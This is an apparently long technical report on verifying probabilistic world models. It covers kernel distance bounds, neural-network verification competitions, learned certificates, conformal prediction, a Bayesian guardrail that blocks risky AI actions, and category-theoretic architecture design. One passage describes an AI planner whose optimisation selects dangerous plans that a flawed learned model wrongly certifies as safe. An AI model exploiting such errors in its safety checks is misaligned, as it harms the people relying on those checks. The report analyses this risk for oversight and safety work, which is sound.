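Exact inference gives the right answer for the model as written, but the numbers in the model are estimates. Suppose the warehouse's delivery table gives a late delivery a probability of 0.5 in a storm, based on last year's records, and this year's records give 0.49. In a Markov category the two tables are different kernels. The laws can't express that they nearly agree, so a proof about one table establishes nothing about the other. Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* that, for random programs, measuring how far apart two behaviours are is more informative than asking whether they are equal. A verifier also needs to know how the distances between components affect the distance between the systems built from them.

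### A distance between kernels

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.49, 0.51) are 0.01 apart, so no event's probability differs by more than 0.01. The distance between two kernels is the largest such distance over all inputs. Using the worst case is cautious, because a component's designer may not know which inputs it will receive inside a larger model.

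Suppose the real delivery kernel D′ is within 0.01 of the model's D, and the real stock kernel S′ is within 0.005 of the model's S. To compare the two composites, we replace one kernel at a time:

- Replacing D with D′ in front of S moves at most 0.01 of probability between "late" and "on time". Each unit of probability moved changes the chance of a stockout by at most 1, so the total change is at most 0.01.
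- Replacing S with S′ behind D′ changes the chance of a stockout by at most 0.005 for each kind of delivery, so the average over deliveries also changes by at most 0.005.

The same argument works for any kernels and any event. With d for distance and a semicolon for sequential composition, it gives

d(D;S, D′;S′) ≤ d(D, D′) + d(S, S′).

In the warehouse the bound is 0.015, so the probability of a stockout is at most 0.0732 + 0.015 = 0.0882.

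The bound on the first replacement was looser than necessary, because moving a unit of probability from "on time" to "late" raises the chance of a stockout by 0.38 (from 0.02 to 0.4), not by 1. The largest distance between any two rows of a kernel is its contraction coefficient, and passing an error through the kernel multiplies it by at most this coefficient. The bound becomes 0.38 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.0088, so the probability of a stockout is at most 0.082. The verifier can calculate the coefficient from the model's stock table, without knowing the real one.

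No better bound follows from these two errors. If late deliveries are 0.01 more likely than in the model in all weathers, and stockouts are 0.005 more likely after every kind of delivery, the true probability of a stockout is 0.15 × 0.405 + 0.85 × 0.025 = 0.082. This exceeds the specified limit of 0.08, although the model meets it.

### A thousand steps

A model of a controlled system usually applies the same kernel at every step. If the kernel has an error of 0.001, the errors add up to a bound of 1 after 1,000 steps. No two distributions are further apart than 1, so this bound gives no information.

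A more careful argument gives a slightly tighter bound. One can simulate the model and the real system side by side so that, if they have agreed so far, they agree on the next step with probability at least 0.999. They still agree after 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368, so the distance is at most about 0.632. This is the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula of Dalrymple and colleagues again. Some systems reach this bound. If the model assumes that a machine never breaks, but it actually breaks permanently with probability 0.001 at each step, the true chance that it has broken after 1,000 steps is about 0.632.

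Contraction can prevent this build-up. If the kernel has a contraction coefficient of 0.9, each step multiplies the error by at most 0.9 and adds at most 0.001. The bound rises from 0.001 to 0.0019 to 0.00271, and never exceeds 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01. Suppose the probability of a storm is 0.92 after a stormy day and 0.02 after a calm one. In the long run, 20 per cent of days are stormy. If both probabilities are really 0.001 higher, the figure is 21 per cent, so the error reaches the bound of 0.01 here too.

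The cap applies to the state on any one day. A complete history includes the effects of every past discrepancy, so its error can keep growing. A specification such as "no spill in ten years" is about the history, so the cap from contraction doesn't apply to it.

Systems contract when the influence of their past states fades. A queue with spare capacity contracts because it empties regularly. A computer that restarts from a clean copy every night also contracts, because its state after the restart doesn't depend on its state before. Where something accumulates, such as metal fatigue or contamination in soil, the influence of the past fades slowly or not at all. A system with two states that it can never leave, such as "patient recovered" and "patient dead", always has a contraction coefficient of 1.

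Even a system that eventually forgets its starting state may not contract in a single step. Backlogs of 1 order and 9 orders can't reach the same value in one step, so the one-step coefficient is 1, but they may well do so over a week. An analyst can therefore treat a week as one step. If the weekly coefficient is 0.5 and the weekly error is 0.007, the error at the end of any week is at most 0.014.

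### Equations with an error attached

In a metric-enriched category, any two models of the same type have a distance between them. When models are composed, in sequence or in parallel, the distance between two composites is at most the sum of the distances between their corresponding parts. Finite tables with total variation distance form such a category. The definition lets people reason about approximation much as they reason about equality.

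In *Quantitative Algebraic Reasoning*, Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin (2016) introduced the notation a =ε b, which they read as "a is approximately equal to b up to an error of ε". Quantitative equations define a distance between expressions, whereas ordinary equations sort them into groups of equals, according to *On the Axiomatizability of Quantitative Algebras* (2018). Lobbia and colleagues extended the method to string diagrams. The original version lets an expression use a variable any number of times, which is unsafe when the variable stands for a random draw.

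Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld (2025), in *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories*, give a full set of rules for total variation distance. The main ones are:

- If f is within δ of g, and g is within ε of h, then f is within δ + ε of h.
- If f is within δ of f′, it stays within δ when the same kernel comes before both, or after both.
- If f is within δ of f′, and g is within ε of g′, then a process that runs f with probability p and g otherwise is within pδ + (1 − p)ε of one that does the same with f′ and g′.

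The contraction coefficient doesn't appear in these rules, but one can derive the bound of 0.0088 from them:

1. Split the stock kernel S into two branches. With probability 0.62 it ignores the delivery and produces a stockout with probability 0.02/0.62. With probability 0.38 it produces a stockout exactly when the delivery is late. The chance of a stockout is then 0.02 after a punctual delivery and 0.02 + 0.38 = 0.4 after a late one, as in the table.
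2. In the branch that ignores the delivery, D and D′ feed into a discard, and a Markov category treats any two kernels as equal once their outputs are discarded. The error is 0.
3. In the other branch the error is still 0.01.
4. By the rule for random choices, D;S is within 0.62 × 0 + 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0038 of D′;S.
5. D′;S is within 0.005 of D′;S′, because S is within 0.005 of S′.
6. Adding the two errors, D;S is within 0.0088 of D′;S′.

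The rule for random choices also helps when a kernel is poorly known for rare inputs. Late deliveries are uncommon, so the owner might know the "late" row of the stock table only to within 0.03 and the "on time" row to within 0.001. The worst-case error bound over inputs is 0.03, but weighting each row's bound by its probability under the model gives 0.14 × 0.03 + 0.86 × 0.001, or about 0.005.

A proof system is sound if every bound it derives is true. Di Giorgio and colleagues call it complete if it can derive the exact distance between any two kernels of the same type. They prove both properties for kernels whose inputs and outputs are strings of bits. Lobbia and colleagues prove a similar theorem for finite tables. They use only one kind of approximate axiom, by which two mixtures that share a part of weight 1 − λ are at most λ apart. For example, (0.14, 0.86) and (0.15, 0.85) share 0.99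 of their probability, so they are at most 0.01 apart.

In their diagrams, parallel wires stand for alternatives, only one of which occurs, so the error of two kernels side by side is the larger of their errors, not the sum. They note that this rule can't hold for kernels in sequence. That is correct, although their printed example doesn't show it, because the distance they give as 3/4 is actually 1/4. Suppose a model gives probability 0 to late deliveries and to stockouts after punctual ones, when each really has probability 0.1. If late deliveries always cause a stockout, both in the model and in reality, the modelled chance of a stockout is 0 and the true chance is 0.19, although neither kernel is off by more than 0.1.

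Completeness applies to kernels whose tables are known, but a verifier knows the real kernel only through an error bound. Completeness also doesn't guarantee a short proof. The proof that split S into branches of 0.62 and 0.38 was short because somebody found that split. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2026) gives a completeness proof for another distance, in which the standard form of a distribution is a tree that doubles in size with each additional bit, so a distribution over thirty bits needs about a billion leaves.

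### Conditioning

None of these rules covers conditioning on an observation, which can enlarge an error. The model's joint distribution of delivery and stock is within 0.015 of the true one. After conditioning on an event, the error is at most the joint error divided by the event's probability. For a stockout this is 0.015/0.0732, or 0.20. The manager's estimate for "late" is 0.765, so she can conclude from the bound only that the true probability is between about 0.56 and 0.97. In the worst case for stockouts above, the true probability is 0.741, so the bound is loose there. But for an alarm that occurs once in a hundred days under the model, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. This is a serious gap because monitoring involves rare alarms. Di Giorgio and colleagues leave conditioning to future work.

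### Errors that shrink with repetition

They study a process that repeats a step k times, carrying a state from each step to the next, where k is left unspecified. A typical result is that if two ways of arranging one step differ by a, then k steps differ by at most ka. They call two processes asymptotically equivalent if the distance between them still goes to zero as k grows when multiplied by any power of k. Composition and repetition preserve this relation, because k times such a small error is still small in the same sense.

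The definition comes from cryptography, where k might be the length of a key, which the cryptographer can choose. A guess matches a random k-bit key with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The paper also shows that a coin becomes nearly fair after k steps if it is turned over with probability p at each step. For p = 0.6, the paper's bound on the error is 0.2ᵏ, or about one in ten million after ten steps. The error shrinks by contraction again, because the kernel for one step has a contraction coefficient of 0.2.

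An engineer with a fitted model has no such parameter to increase. The 0.001 error comes from the data, and taking more steps only applies the faulty kernel more often. To describe Markov processes, Bacci, Mardare and colleagues (2018) extend the algebraic theory with operations that shrink distances. An engineer could use these operations only after showing that the system contracts.

### Other distances

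Relative entropy compares two distributions by adding up p log(p/q) over all outcomes, where p is the real probability and q the model's. For kernels, we again take the worst input. Sarkis and Zanasi, whose work ARIA partly funded, give a complete set of rules for relative entropy. These include the chain rule, which splits the relative entropy between two joint distributions exactly into a contribution from each step. In the worst case above, the delivery contributes 0.00041, the stock after a late delivery 0.15 × 0.00005, and the stock after a punctual one 0.85 × 0.00059, for a total of 0.00092.

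Relative entropy adds up over steps, as total variation does, but small errors in common events add much less to it. Suppose the model treats a coin as fair when it lands heads with probability 0.501. The total variation distance is 0.001 and the relative entropy is 0.000002. After 1,000 tosses the relative entropy is 0.002. Total variation is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, so the distance for the whole sequence is at most 0.032, compared with the bound of 0.632 from total variation alone.

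The relative entropy for the machine is infinite after a single step, because the model gives probability zero to a breakdown, which can happen. The coin and machine models are equally good in total variation. Relative entropy distinguishes them, provided the true distribution is the first argument. With the arguments reversed, the relative entropy for the machine is only 0.001.

Sarkis and Zanasi extend their rules to the Rényi divergences, a family that includes relative entropy. One extreme of the family is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the real and modelled probabilities of any outcome. These ratios multiply from step to step.

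Suppose a model gives some harm a probability of one in a million, either in a single step or over a run of 1,000 steps. The highest real probability compatible with each kind of bound is:

| Bound on each step's error | Harm in one step | Harm over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Relative entropy of 0.000002 | 0.0000036 | 0.0004 |
| Largest ratio of 1.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000027 |

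The bound in the last row is by far the most useful, but it is also the hardest to justify, because it requires the model to be accurate to within a tenth of a per cent about events that perhaps nobody has ever seen.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other, so it takes account of how far apart outcomes are. If the stock is 62.6 tonnes and the model predicts 62.5, the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 tonnes. This suits physical quantities much better. The warehouse in section 2 sells half its stock each day, so an error in the stock halves by the next day. If the model's deliveries are wrong by at most 1 tonne on average, its stock is never wrong by more than 2 tonnes on average. The total variation distance wouldn't contract here, because unequal stock levels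 stay unequal.

Composing Wasserstein bounds requires knowing how much each kernel stretches or shrinks distances. In an epidemic where cases grow by 10 per cent a day, an initial discrepancy grows to 117 times its size after 50 days. The 2016 theory includes equations for Wasserstein distances between distributions, but Lobbia and colleagues leave open how to represent them in string diagrams, where the wires would have to carry information about distances between values.

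Wasserstein distance can stay small even when a model misses a rare, serious event. Omitting a one-in-a-million chance of a 1,000-tonne spill adds only 0.001 tonnes to the distance. Using the distance to bound the probability of crossing a threshold also requires a margin. If the distance is 2 tonnes, the real probability that stock falls below 40 tonnes is at most the model's probability that it falls below 50 tonnes, plus 2/10 (the distance divided by the 10-tonne margin).

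### One in a million

A total variation distance of 0.001 is not enough to certify that the probability of harm is below one in a million, because a system that never causes harm and one that causes it once in a thousand runs may be only 0.001 apart. To certify one in a million from this distance alone, the error would have to be below one in a million.

Using the model's structure can sometimes give a tighter bound than adding the errors. Suppose a toxic gas escapes from a plant only if an automatic shut-off, a relief valve and a containment wall all fail. In the model, each fails with probability 0.01 regardless of the others, so the gas escapes with probability one in a million. If each of the three kernels has an error of at most 0.001, adding the errors gives a bound of 0.003, which is useless for an event this rare. But each barrier fails with probability at most 0.011, even when the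 others have failed, because the distance between kernels is measured at the worst input. The probability of an escape is therefore at most 0.011³, or about 1.3 in a million. In effect, this replaces each kernel with a sound over-approximation and multiplies the worst-case probabilities.

Engineers can check these smaller errors. Measuring a failure rate of 0.01 to within 0.001 takes about 38,000 tests. To test the wall, they can switch off the other two barriers instead of waiting for both to fail by chance. But a test rig is unlikely to reveal a common cause, such as a flood that disables all three barriers at once. If that happened in only one run in 100,000, gas would escape about ten times as often as the model predicts.

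## Whether a neural network can be a component of a verified model

Engineers can test a relief valve on a rig, but many of the systems ARIA wants to model also contain neural networks, whose errors are harder to bound. Ammann calls this "less a semantic challenge than a practical one". She argues that a neural network is a continuous function, which the programme's common substrate already accommodates. She also wants the substrate to expose the arrays of numbers inside a network so that storage and inference algorithms can use them. She is right about the semantics, but that helps very little with verification.

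### What the type of a network guarantees

A network that maps a temperature to a valve setting is a kernel that returns one output with certainty. A network that turns random noise into images is also a kernel, because the noise gives a distribution over images. A language model is a kernel because it takes a text and returns probabilities, summing to 1, for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Feeding its output back in gives a distribution over longer texts. Some networks round numbers internally and so aren't continuous, but kernels don't have to be. All of Fritz's laws hold for these networks because they are kernels.

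The rules of composition also hold for a network with random weights. Suppose a badly trained network replaced the warehouse's delivery table and gave late deliveries a probability of 0.9 in calm weather. The diagram would still compose, but the calculated probability of a stockout would be 0.35 instead of 0.073.

*A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (Mahadevan, 2025) uses a large language model to build a Markov category whose arrows represent the probabilities of phrases. "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" give different arrows, and the axioms don't relate them. Real models usually do assign different next-word probabilities after such paraphrases. Mahadevan wants to treat the two arrows as equivalent in a looser sense taken from homotopy theory, the study of when one shape can deform continuously into another.

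This may be useful for studying meaning, but a verifier couldn't use the equivalence to swap one phrase for the other in a proof. If the model gives "On the Origin of Species" a probability of 0.6 after one phrase and 0.5 after the other, the swap introduces an error of at least 0.1, even though the phrases mean the same thing. A model that completes both phrases with "Hamlet" would also satisfy the axioms.

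A network that controls a system is a program with fixed, known weights, so whether it behaves safely in a given world model is a mathematical question. A network that is part of the world model, such as one that forecasts electricity demand, must also be accurate about the world, and nobody can establish that by studying its weights.

### Bounding a controller's output

Take a tiny controller for a cooling valve. Its input x is the temperature's deviation from normal, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

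y = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 1).

The valve starts to open at x = 0 and is fully open, with y = 1, from x = 0.5 upwards. Engineers call the function max(0, ·) a ReLU, and many networks consist of layers of them with weighted sums in between. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. Tests at individual temperatures can't prove this, so verifiers calculate bounds that hold for all inputs at once:

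- Interval propagation passes ranges through the network. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. The bound is loose because, as in Omohundro's x − x example, it treats the two x's as unrelated.
- Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Over the whole range, the first term is at most x + 1 and the second is at least x − 0.5. The x cancels, so y is at most 1.5.
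- Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. If x is below 0, both terms are 0. If x is above 0, the first term is exactly 2x and the second is at least 2x − 1, so y is at most 1.

Only splitting into cases proves the specification. In the worst case each ReLU doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by splitting only where the linear bounds are too loose. They also adjust the bounds. Any line a(2x − 1) with a between 0 and 1 lies below the second term, and a = 0.5 gives the best bound on y here.

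No known method verifies every network quickly, because a network with one layer of ReLUs can encode a logical formula, as Cooper's Bayesian networks could. An annual competition for neural-network verifiers includes tests that use this encoding, with up to 100 logical variables.

### How large the verified networks are

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics chip. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 benchmarks. The 2026 track had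 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN's results on some of them show what verifiers find easy and hard:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power flow in an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
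| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Early attempts to answer the 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three of the tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its verification queries allowed only one pixel to change, whereas transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Training a network to be easier to verify helps but reduces its accuracy. One such network labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 per cent that tiny changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged. For a wider version of the same network, 14 per cent of the checks timed out after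 1,000 seconds.

The power-flow benchmark is close to what ARIA wants. Its networks predict how to run a grid for a given demand, and the test is whether any demand near a known case leads to a serious violation of limits on voltage, generation or the power in a line. Image benchmarks mostly test something weaker. They check whether a small change to one picture can change its label, so a network that consistently labels a pedestrian as a lamp post would pass.

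The verifiers can be wrong. One benchmark contains hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on it, while NeuralSAT, another strong tool, gave eight. On the transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, far more than any rival. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "safe" would probably score just as well. The judges also penalised ACT for ten answers elsewhere in the competition. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that a separate program could check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

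Many verifiers also ignore rounding, so the proof may be about a slightly different function from the one that runs.

Ammann expects AI to make such tools much easier to build, and there is now some evidence for this. Two people built Vibecheck over two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It came second, settling 3,108 questions with no penalties.

### Networks as certificates

A network can also be the certificate. For the order backlog, a short formula bounded the chance of failure. When nobody can find such a formula, developers train a network V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V violates one of the certificate's conditions. A solver then checks the conditions in every state. If it finds a state where a condition fails, developers add that state to the training data and resume training.

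*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies this to computer chips. Suppose a counter repeatedly runs from 0 to 7, and the specification is that, from any point, it must eventually reach 7. A run that broke the specification would never reach 7 after some point. From then on, the function V = 7 − count would fall by 1 at every tick, but it can't fall below 0, so no such run exists. The method learns functions like this from random simulations. The solver only has to check single ticks for the guarantee to cover runs of any length. Converting the network to whole-number arithmetic before the check removes the problem of rounding.

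A prototype was tested on 194 hardware problems. For any time limit below five hours, it solved on average 60 per cent more of them than ABC and 34 per cent more than nuXmv, both academic tools, and 11 per cent more than the leading commercial tool. It was faster than the commercial tool on 75 per cent of the problems, and ten times faster on 29 per cent.

Chips have no randomness in this model. For random systems, *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) trains a controller and a certificate together. The system must reach a target and avoid an unsafe region. The certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least some number λ in the unsafe region. Until the system reaches the target or the unsafe region, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step, so the system can't avoid both forever. As with the backlog's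 certificate, this bounds the chance of failure, here by 1/λ. With λ = 20, the controller succeeds with probability at least 0.95.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) chains such controllers together. It splits a long task into steps, each starting in the region that the previous one had to reach. A step's certificate holds for every starting point in its region, so the success probabilities multiply. Nine steps at 0.95 guarantee only 0.63 overall, and an overall guarantee of 0.9 needs nearly 0.99 per step. Žikelić and colleagues therefore prove an exponentially tighter bound for the same certificates, and train only the steps that the overall task needs.

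They demonstrated the method in one simulated environment, a set of nine rooms with random disturbances. It requires a bounded state space and known dynamics, and it composes steps in sequence, which is the easier kind of composition. Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy have since extended supermartingale certificates to specifications about what must happen repeatedly, in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024).

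Ammann now counts reach-avoid certificates among those her programme should support. She wants the programme's database to store them beside the models they certify, and to return counterexamples to the AI agents searching for the next attempt. She hopes the checker can stay small and trusted, but for neural certificates it is currently a solver or a tool like α,β-CROWN, which is a large program. The computation needed for a check also tends to grow fast with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10¹² for six, and the competition's control certificates cover at most six variables.

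A small neural controller that reads measured quantities can now be given a specification about temperatures or voltages, and a verifier can handle the network. For such controllers, this largely answers the sceptics' objections that networks are too large to verify and that nobody can specify what a learned component should do. The size objection still holds for language models, since even VGG16 is far smaller than a model with billions of parameters. The specification objection still applies when the controller's input is a camera image.

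### Networks that describe the world

One competition benchmark avoids the problem of cameras by adding a generative network to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The generative network produces the images from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two represent variations in the surroundings. Together, the networks turn these numbers into a steering command, and the specification requires the command to stay close to the value given by a simple formula. Nine tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's questions.

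However, the generator is now part of the world model, and the proofs cover only the images it can produce. If it never learned to produce images of wet taxiways, the proofs don't apply to them.

In another benchmark, tools must determine whether a small drone's controller is stable. The benchmark uses a single network with 275 parameters, which includes a learned approximation of the drone's flight dynamics. Two tools settled all 80 cases, and no other tool proved any. The proofs are about the approximation, but engineers know a drone's equations of motion, so they could in principle bound the approximation's error and add it to the proof. Engineers have records of electricity demand but no such equations for it.

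### What 3,000 successful forecasts show

Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's demand as a range, and a forecast fails if actual demand falls outside that range. If the true failure rate were 0.001, the chance of 3,000 independent forecasts without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So 3,000 forecasts without a failure support a failure rate below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. With one failure, the same conclusion would require about 4,740 forecasts.

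The conclusion applies only to days like the tested ones. A network with a failure rate below 0.001 could still fail on every snowy public holiday, if such days are rarer than one in a thousand. Composing the network with other components generally requires a bound on its error for the worst input, which is what the distance between kernels measures, and on those holidays the error could be as large as 1.

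An average can be enough if the modeller knows how the network's inputs will be distributed. If no kind of day is more than five times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most 0.005. But a controller affects which inputs occur. Suppose an AI system searches 10,000 plans for running the grid, and the learned model wrongly passes one in a thousand as safe. About ten dangerous plans then look safe. If they also look cheap because they skip some precaution, the search will tend to choose one of them, so the failure rate among chosen plans could be close to 1. This seems to be the most serious problem with statistical evidence about learned world models, because the AI system's optimisation makes the test results unrepresentative.

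Žikelić and colleagues point out another limit. Trials are finite, but some specifications, such as eventually reaching a target with no deadline, can be violated only by an infinitely long run.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds the forecast ranges from past errors. Suppose we sort the errors of 99 past forecasts by size. If tomorrow's error arises in the same way as these, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so with probability at least 0.95 it is no larger than the 95th smallest past error. The forecast plus or minus that error therefore gives a range with at least 95 per cent coverage. The argument works for any network, however large or badly trained, but a bad network produces wide ranges.

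The coverage is an average over days, so if one day in ten is stormy, it could be 97 per cent in calm weather and 77 per cent in storms. It is also an average over possible sets of past forecasts. With 999 past forecasts, the largest error gives a range that fails with probability at most 0.001 on average. But there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) that the errors in a particular set of 999 are small enough for the range to fail more often than that. To be 95 per cent sure that it doesn't, one needs about 3,000 forecasts, the same as the number of trials.

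Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, use conformal methods to bound a network's outputs from sampled inputs, which requires no data about the world. NNV's developers say, in a description included by Ladner and colleagues, that this scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another tool, SobolBox, searches for failures by sampling and optimisation and classifies a network as safe if its estimated output range contains none. On 21 questions about image generators with just five inputs, it apparently classified two unsafe cases as safe.

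### Intervals around a learned model

Deriving a worst-case bound from measurements requires an assumption about the error between the measured points. Suppose a network predicts an electrical transformer's temperature ten minutes ahead at a fixed load. Engineers measure its error at every whole degree of starting temperature from 0 to 100°C and find that it never exceeds 0.2°C. If they also know that the error can't change by more than 0.6°C for each degree of starting temperature, it is at most 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5°C everywhere in the range, because every starting temperature is within half a degree of a measured one.

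A verifier can then divide the temperatures into cells one degree wide. Suppose bound propagation shows that, for any starting temperature between 80 and 81°C, the network predicts a temperature between 80.2 and 81.1°C. The true temperature will be between 79.7 and 81.6°C, so it ends up in one of three cells. Repeating this for every cell gives a finite model that is a sound over-approximation of the real transformer, and an ordinary model checker can analyse it. If the system is random, each entry in the table becomes a range of probabilities, like the storm probability between 0.05 and 0.2.

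The result depends on the figure of 0.6. A verifier can calculate from the weights how fast the network's prediction changes, but the engineers can learn only from physics how fast the transformer's behaviour can change. The laws of heat flow limit that rate, but no comparable limit exists for a city's demand or a supplier's behaviour. Even with a limit, a model with six variables would need about 10¹² measurements on a grid this fine.

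### A bound from all the plausible theories

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues take a different approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their learner keeps many theories of the world, each with a posterior probability. Before the AI system acts, a guardrail searches for plausible theories that predict harm from the action, and blocks the action if the predicted risk is too high. Younesse Kaddar, a co-author, also worked on SafeStan.

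To use the worst plausible theory as a bound, we need to know how low the posterior probability of the true theory can fall. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of this probability is a supermartingale. So, by the same argument that bounded the backlog, there is at least a 0.95 probability that the true theory's posterior always stays above 5 per cent of its prior. If its prior was 0.01, the guardrail can ignore any theory whose posterior is below 0.0005.

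Suppose the AI system wants to raise the load on a transformer, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works as designed | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Cooling is partly blocked | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Insulation is already damaged | 0.001 | 0.3 |

The average risk across the theories is about 0.0014, which would meet a limit of 0.01. But the highest risk under any theory above the threshold is 0.3, so the guardrail blocks the action. This caution is deliberate, because the average would understate the risk by a factor of more than 200 if the insulation were damaged.

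The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the learner's list. A longer list makes this less likely but also makes the guardrail stricter. With 10³⁰ equally likely theories, the threshold falls to 5 × 10⁻³². A wrong theory that loses 10 per cent of its probability relative to the true one every day would still affect the guardrail for almost two years. The data can't distinguish theories that differ only about an action nobody has tried, so the guardrail might forbid that action forever. That would be right for releasing an unfamiliar pathogen, but the guardrail would also block many harmless new actions.

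No computer could go through such a list, so in practice a neural network would have to approximate the posterior and search for the worst theory. If it overlooked the damaged insulation, the bound would drop from 0.3 to 0.02 without warning. A solver can check a neural certificate efficiently, but nobody has an efficient way to check that this search missed nothing. Until someone finds one, the proposal requires us to trust a learned search instead of a learned world model.

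The sceptics' objection therefore mostly holds for learned parts of a world model, except where physics limits how far the network can be wrong. Modellers can sometimes make the proof independent of the network, as with the electrical transformer whose circuit breaker limits the load. A grid operator can use a learned forecast of demand to plan for that transformer, because a bad forecast only makes the breaker trip more often, which cuts off customers but doesn't invalidate the proof.

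## Whether category theory can describe and design neural network architectures

A verifier tries to bound the output of a trained network. Some category theorists would rather start with the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections before training sets the weights. If an architecture guarantees a property for any weights, nobody has to check that property after training.

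*Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard et al., 2024) makes the boldest claim of this kind. It argues that engineers describe networks either by the constraints a network should satisfy or by the numerical operations it performs, and that no existing theory connects the two well. There is good evidence that category theory can describe many known architectures, but almost none so far that it helps to design better ones.

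### A layer that respects a symmetry

Suppose a layer reads yesterday's demand at two identical warehouses, x₁ and x₂, and forecasts today's:

y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂
y₂ = cx₁ + dx₂

The order of the warehouses is arbitrary, so swapping two warehouses' inputs should swap their forecasts. A layer that behaves this way is equivariant. A group of transformations is a set in which any two can be combined and any one can be undone. A function f is equivariant to the group if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x.

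If we swap the inputs, the first forecast becomes ax₂ + bx₁. If we swap the forecasts instead, the first becomes cx₁ + dx₂. These agree for all inputs only if b = c and a = d, so the layer's matrix has to be

```
a  b
b  a
```

and it has two weights instead of four. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, demands of 10 and 20 give forecasts of 11 and 16, while demands of 20 and 10 give 16 and 11. Engineers call this weight sharing. For a row of 1,000 pixels and sideways shifts that wrap around at the ends, the same argument cuts a million weights to 1,000. The result is a convolutional layer, long the standard component of image classifiers.

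A layer is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input doesn't change the output. For a linear layer whose matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), invariance to swapping two input pixels requires a = b and c = d, so the columns must be equal. Gavranović and colleagues do this calculation but print a matrix with equal rows, a slip that doesn't affect the theory. If both rows are (1, 3), the input (1, 0) gives (1, 1) and the input (0, 1) gives (3, 3), so the layer isn't invariant.

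### From symmetries to lists and trees

Groups cover only transformations that can be undone, but many algorithms discard information, such as every route except the shortest. Gavranović and colleagues therefore replace the group with a monad, a more general structure. For the swap, the monad pairs each input with a transformation and has a rule for merging two successive transformations into one. An algebra of the monad applies the transformation, so it turns "swap, (10, 20)" into (20, 10). A homomorphism between two algebras is a map that gives the same result whether the transformation comes before or after it, which in this case is exactly equivariance.

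The same vocabulary fits data that grow step by step. A list is either empty or an item attached to a shorter list. To process lists of any length, one needs only a value for the empty list and a rule that combines a new item with the result so far. For the warehouse that sells half its stock each day, the value for the empty list is 0, and the rule halves the stock and adds the day's delivery. Deliveries of 20, 30 and 40 tonnes leave stocks of 20, 40 and 60 tonnes.

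The homomorphism condition now requires that attaching an item and then processing the whole list gives the same result as processing the shorter list and then applying the rule to the item. Exactly one function satisfies this for a given starting value and rule. (Strictly, lists use a simpler structure without the merging rule, but one can convert it into a monad.)

In a recurrent neural network, the rule is a small network with learned weights, called a cell. A tree is either a leaf or a pair of smaller trees, so it needs one rule for leaves and another for joining two results. Learning both rules gives a recursive neural network, which can process a sentence by following its grammatical structure. Reversing the arrows describes systems that keep running, including the Moore machines of DOTS. A Moore machine with learned rules is a kind of recurrent network, so a learned component at least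 has the right form to plug into a DOTS diagram.

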